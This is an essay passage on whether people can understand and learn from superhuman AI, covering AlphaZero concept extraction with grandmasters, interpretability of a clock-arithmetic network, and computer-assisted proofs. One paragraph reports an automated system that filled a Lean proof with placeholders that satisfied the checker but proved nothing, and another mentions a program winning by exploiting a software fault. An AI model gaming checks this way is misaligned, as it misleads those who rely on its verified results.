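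AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers. One of the layers that the researchers studied contains 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights, *v*, on these numbers. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. Then they looked for weights, most of them zero, that satisfied

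*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the lists of numbers for the preferred and rejected sequences. (The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.) Suppose that the lists had only three numbers, and that the preferred move led to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one to (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so they pass. Weights that pass throughout a long sequence may represent something that the program's play tends to increase. Reversing the inequality finds things that its play tends to avoid.

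Schut and colleagues used each candidate concept from the search to pick out example positions, then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on them to see whether it did better on new examples. They discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates at this stage. They then discarded 27 per cent of the remainder because positions from AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than positions from human games did. About 17 in every thousand candidates were left.

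Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
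| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters scored 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 out of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the ten that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence that the grandmasters learned something is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming. The study also had no comparison group who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves, though they think players of this standard do so anyway.

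In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further on, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, although players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six. White stands better after this exchange, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

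Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, and the grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "very nice". Each solution made sense to them once they had seen it, but nobody could say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also say it is unclear what makes the examples a single concept for AlphaZero.

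Physicists have an exact theory of quantum mechanics that few of them find intuitive, whereas the grandmasters seem to have gained some feel for when AlphaZero's ideas applied without having a theory of them. Their feel was limited, since they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. They might have done better with more time, or if they could have tried other moves against AlphaZero and seen its replies.

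The experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It covered only concepts that a simple set of weights could represent, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. The method would have discarded any concepts that a short course of examples could not convey.

### Recognising what a network has learned

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although nobody had trained it to play like a person. AlphaZero and human players had arrived at some of the same ideas, presumably because those ideas help anyone win at chess. This counts against the assumption that a mind with a different history must think in entirely different concepts.

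Researchers have also found a familiar idea inside a network that learned arithmetic in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how they took the network apart and found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation and was not looking up memorised answers.

A clock face shows how this works. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, so the hand points to 2. Five hours after nine o'clock is indeed two o'clock. The network had no clock hands, but it could get the same result from sines and cosines, using identities such as

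cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Nobody had taught it this method. Park points out that the researchers could decode the method only because they already knew the relevant mathematics and recognised it. Someone who had never heard of sines and cosines would have found a mass of multiplications that somehow gave the right answers.

That is a reason for caution about larger networks, which might use methods that mathematicians have not yet discovered. Researchers could invent the missing mathematics, but they might not. The network that did clock arithmetic was tiny compared with current AI systems, and Park notes that no systematic theory yet explains how large networks form concepts.

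### Proofs by computer

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians have dealt with proofs too long for anyone to read ever since. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest such map, and showed that it cannot exist.

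Suppose the smallest such map contained a country with only three neighbours. Without that country the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough for the rest. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the missing country. So the smallest map that needs five colours has no country with three neighbours. Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, so a similar argument for each of those cases would complete the proof. But five neighbours can use up all four colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had overcome this difficulty, and nobody found his mistake for 11 years.

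Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them. Other mathematicians later reduced the number to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a version of the proof with a proof checker. A person can understand why the strategy works and can check any one arrangement. But they cannot see in a single thought why all 633 turn out as they should, and going through them one by one would probably not help.

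Other computer proofs leave even less to understand. In a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the squares of the first two numbers add up to the square of the third. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that it is possible to colour every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue without making any triple all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and a person reading ten bits a second would need about 550,000 careers to finish it. There may be no better explanation than this proof of why the limit is 7,825. If so, a superintelligence would have more patience for the proof than we do but no more insight into the limit.

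A recent AI proof has been much easier to understand. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form a square with unit sides, which gives four such pairs, or two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five. Six is impossible because four points on a plane cannot all be the same distance from one another. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the greatest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that people had developed for other purposes.

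According to Park, nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into a form that others could use, in a companion paper published the same day. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The group also made clear that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve what the model had produced. Park is arguing for more spending on mathematicians, so he has a reason to emphasise their role, but the companion paper supports his account.

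Experts had confirmed and understood this disproof before a computer had checked all of it. One team had an automated system write the proof in Lean, the language used to check Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory that the argument needs, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that satisfied the checker but proved nothing. A second team completed the proof only by assuming the two deepest results it relies on. Those results are well established, so this is no reason to doubt the disproof. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, passed its checks before anyone could explain it.

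The two cases differ in ways that make this unsurprising. The disproof was short enough for a small group to master by the day it appeared, and it used known ideas, though the connection it made between the two fields was new. People therefore seem able to understand a discovery that had escaped them for 80 years if it has a manageable number of steps and uses concepts they know. But the model had learned its mathematics from human work. A machine that had worked out number theory on its own, as AlphaZero worked out how to play chess, might be much harder to follow.

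### Whether it matters that chess is bounded

Chess and Go have fixed rules, a known goal and a finite number of positions. People might be able to follow a superhuman chess program because of these limits. In a domain without them, a stronger mind might reason in ways that nobody could follow. If so, the experiments with games are weak evidence about whether people could understand stronger minds in science, politics or engineering.

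Chess itself provides a counterexample. By working backwards from every possible checkmate, computers have found perfect play for all positions with seven or fewer pieces. In one of them, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force mate. A grandmaster can see that each move is legal and can trust the calculation, but most of the moves have no apparent purpose. We know they are right because a computer has examined all the alternatives. So even a small, completely bounded domain can contain play that nobody understands, and a more intelligent player might not find a simpler explanation either.

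People can also understand results in unbounded domains. Mathematics has no final theorem and no complete list of methods, yet mathematicians understood the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Whether a result has a short explanation in terms that people know or could learn is a better predictor of whether they can understand it than whether its domain is bounded. The queen sacrifice has such an explanation, but the 549-move win apparently does not.

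The fixed rules of a game also make it easier to learn from a stronger player. Players know every legal move and agree on what counts as winning, so they can recognise a good idea they would never have had. Outside games, a stronger mind might do something that nobody had thought of as an option. Even a chess program could win by exploiting a fault in the software that runs the game, and its opponent's knowledge of chess would not help. Results also take longer outside games. A Go player may find out within hours whether a new opening works, but doctors who tried a superintelligence's treatment for ageing might wait decades to learn of its side effects. People would therefore have far fewer chances to learn from experience, however clearly the treatment was explained.

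People sometimes have to understand part of what a stronger mind designs in order to use it. A superintelligence could design a railway network by methods no engineer understood, but passengers would still have to be able to find their trains.

### A mind that is better at everything

AlphaZero is better than people at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but it can only play games and cannot teach. It could not choose suitable examples for the grandmasters, notice where they were confused or offer an analogy, so Schut and colleagues had to extract its concepts and build a course around them. A mind superior to ours in everything would teach better than any human, and might have taught the grandmasters much more in the same time. In this respect the experiments probably underestimate what people could learn from a superintelligence.

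In other respects, learning from a superintelligence may be harder than these cases suggest. The chess players who studied AlphaZero's ideas were among the best in the world, and they were already close enough to those ideas to solve a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. In each of the successes, people also contributed something the machine had not supplied, such as recognising the rotations in the arithmetic network or simplifying the disproof. A superintelligence would be better than us at that work too. If it chose not to do it, we would have to interpret its ideas with abilities weaker than its own in every way.

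All the learners also had some protection against a bad teacher. Chess players can test an idea by playing it out, and mathematicians can check a proof. The grandmasters were scored on how often they agreed with AlphaZero, which makes sense only because AlphaZero's strength at chess is beyond doubt. If a superintelligence taught people a new concept in a subject where only it could judge the answers, rising scores would show only that people were learning to agree with it.
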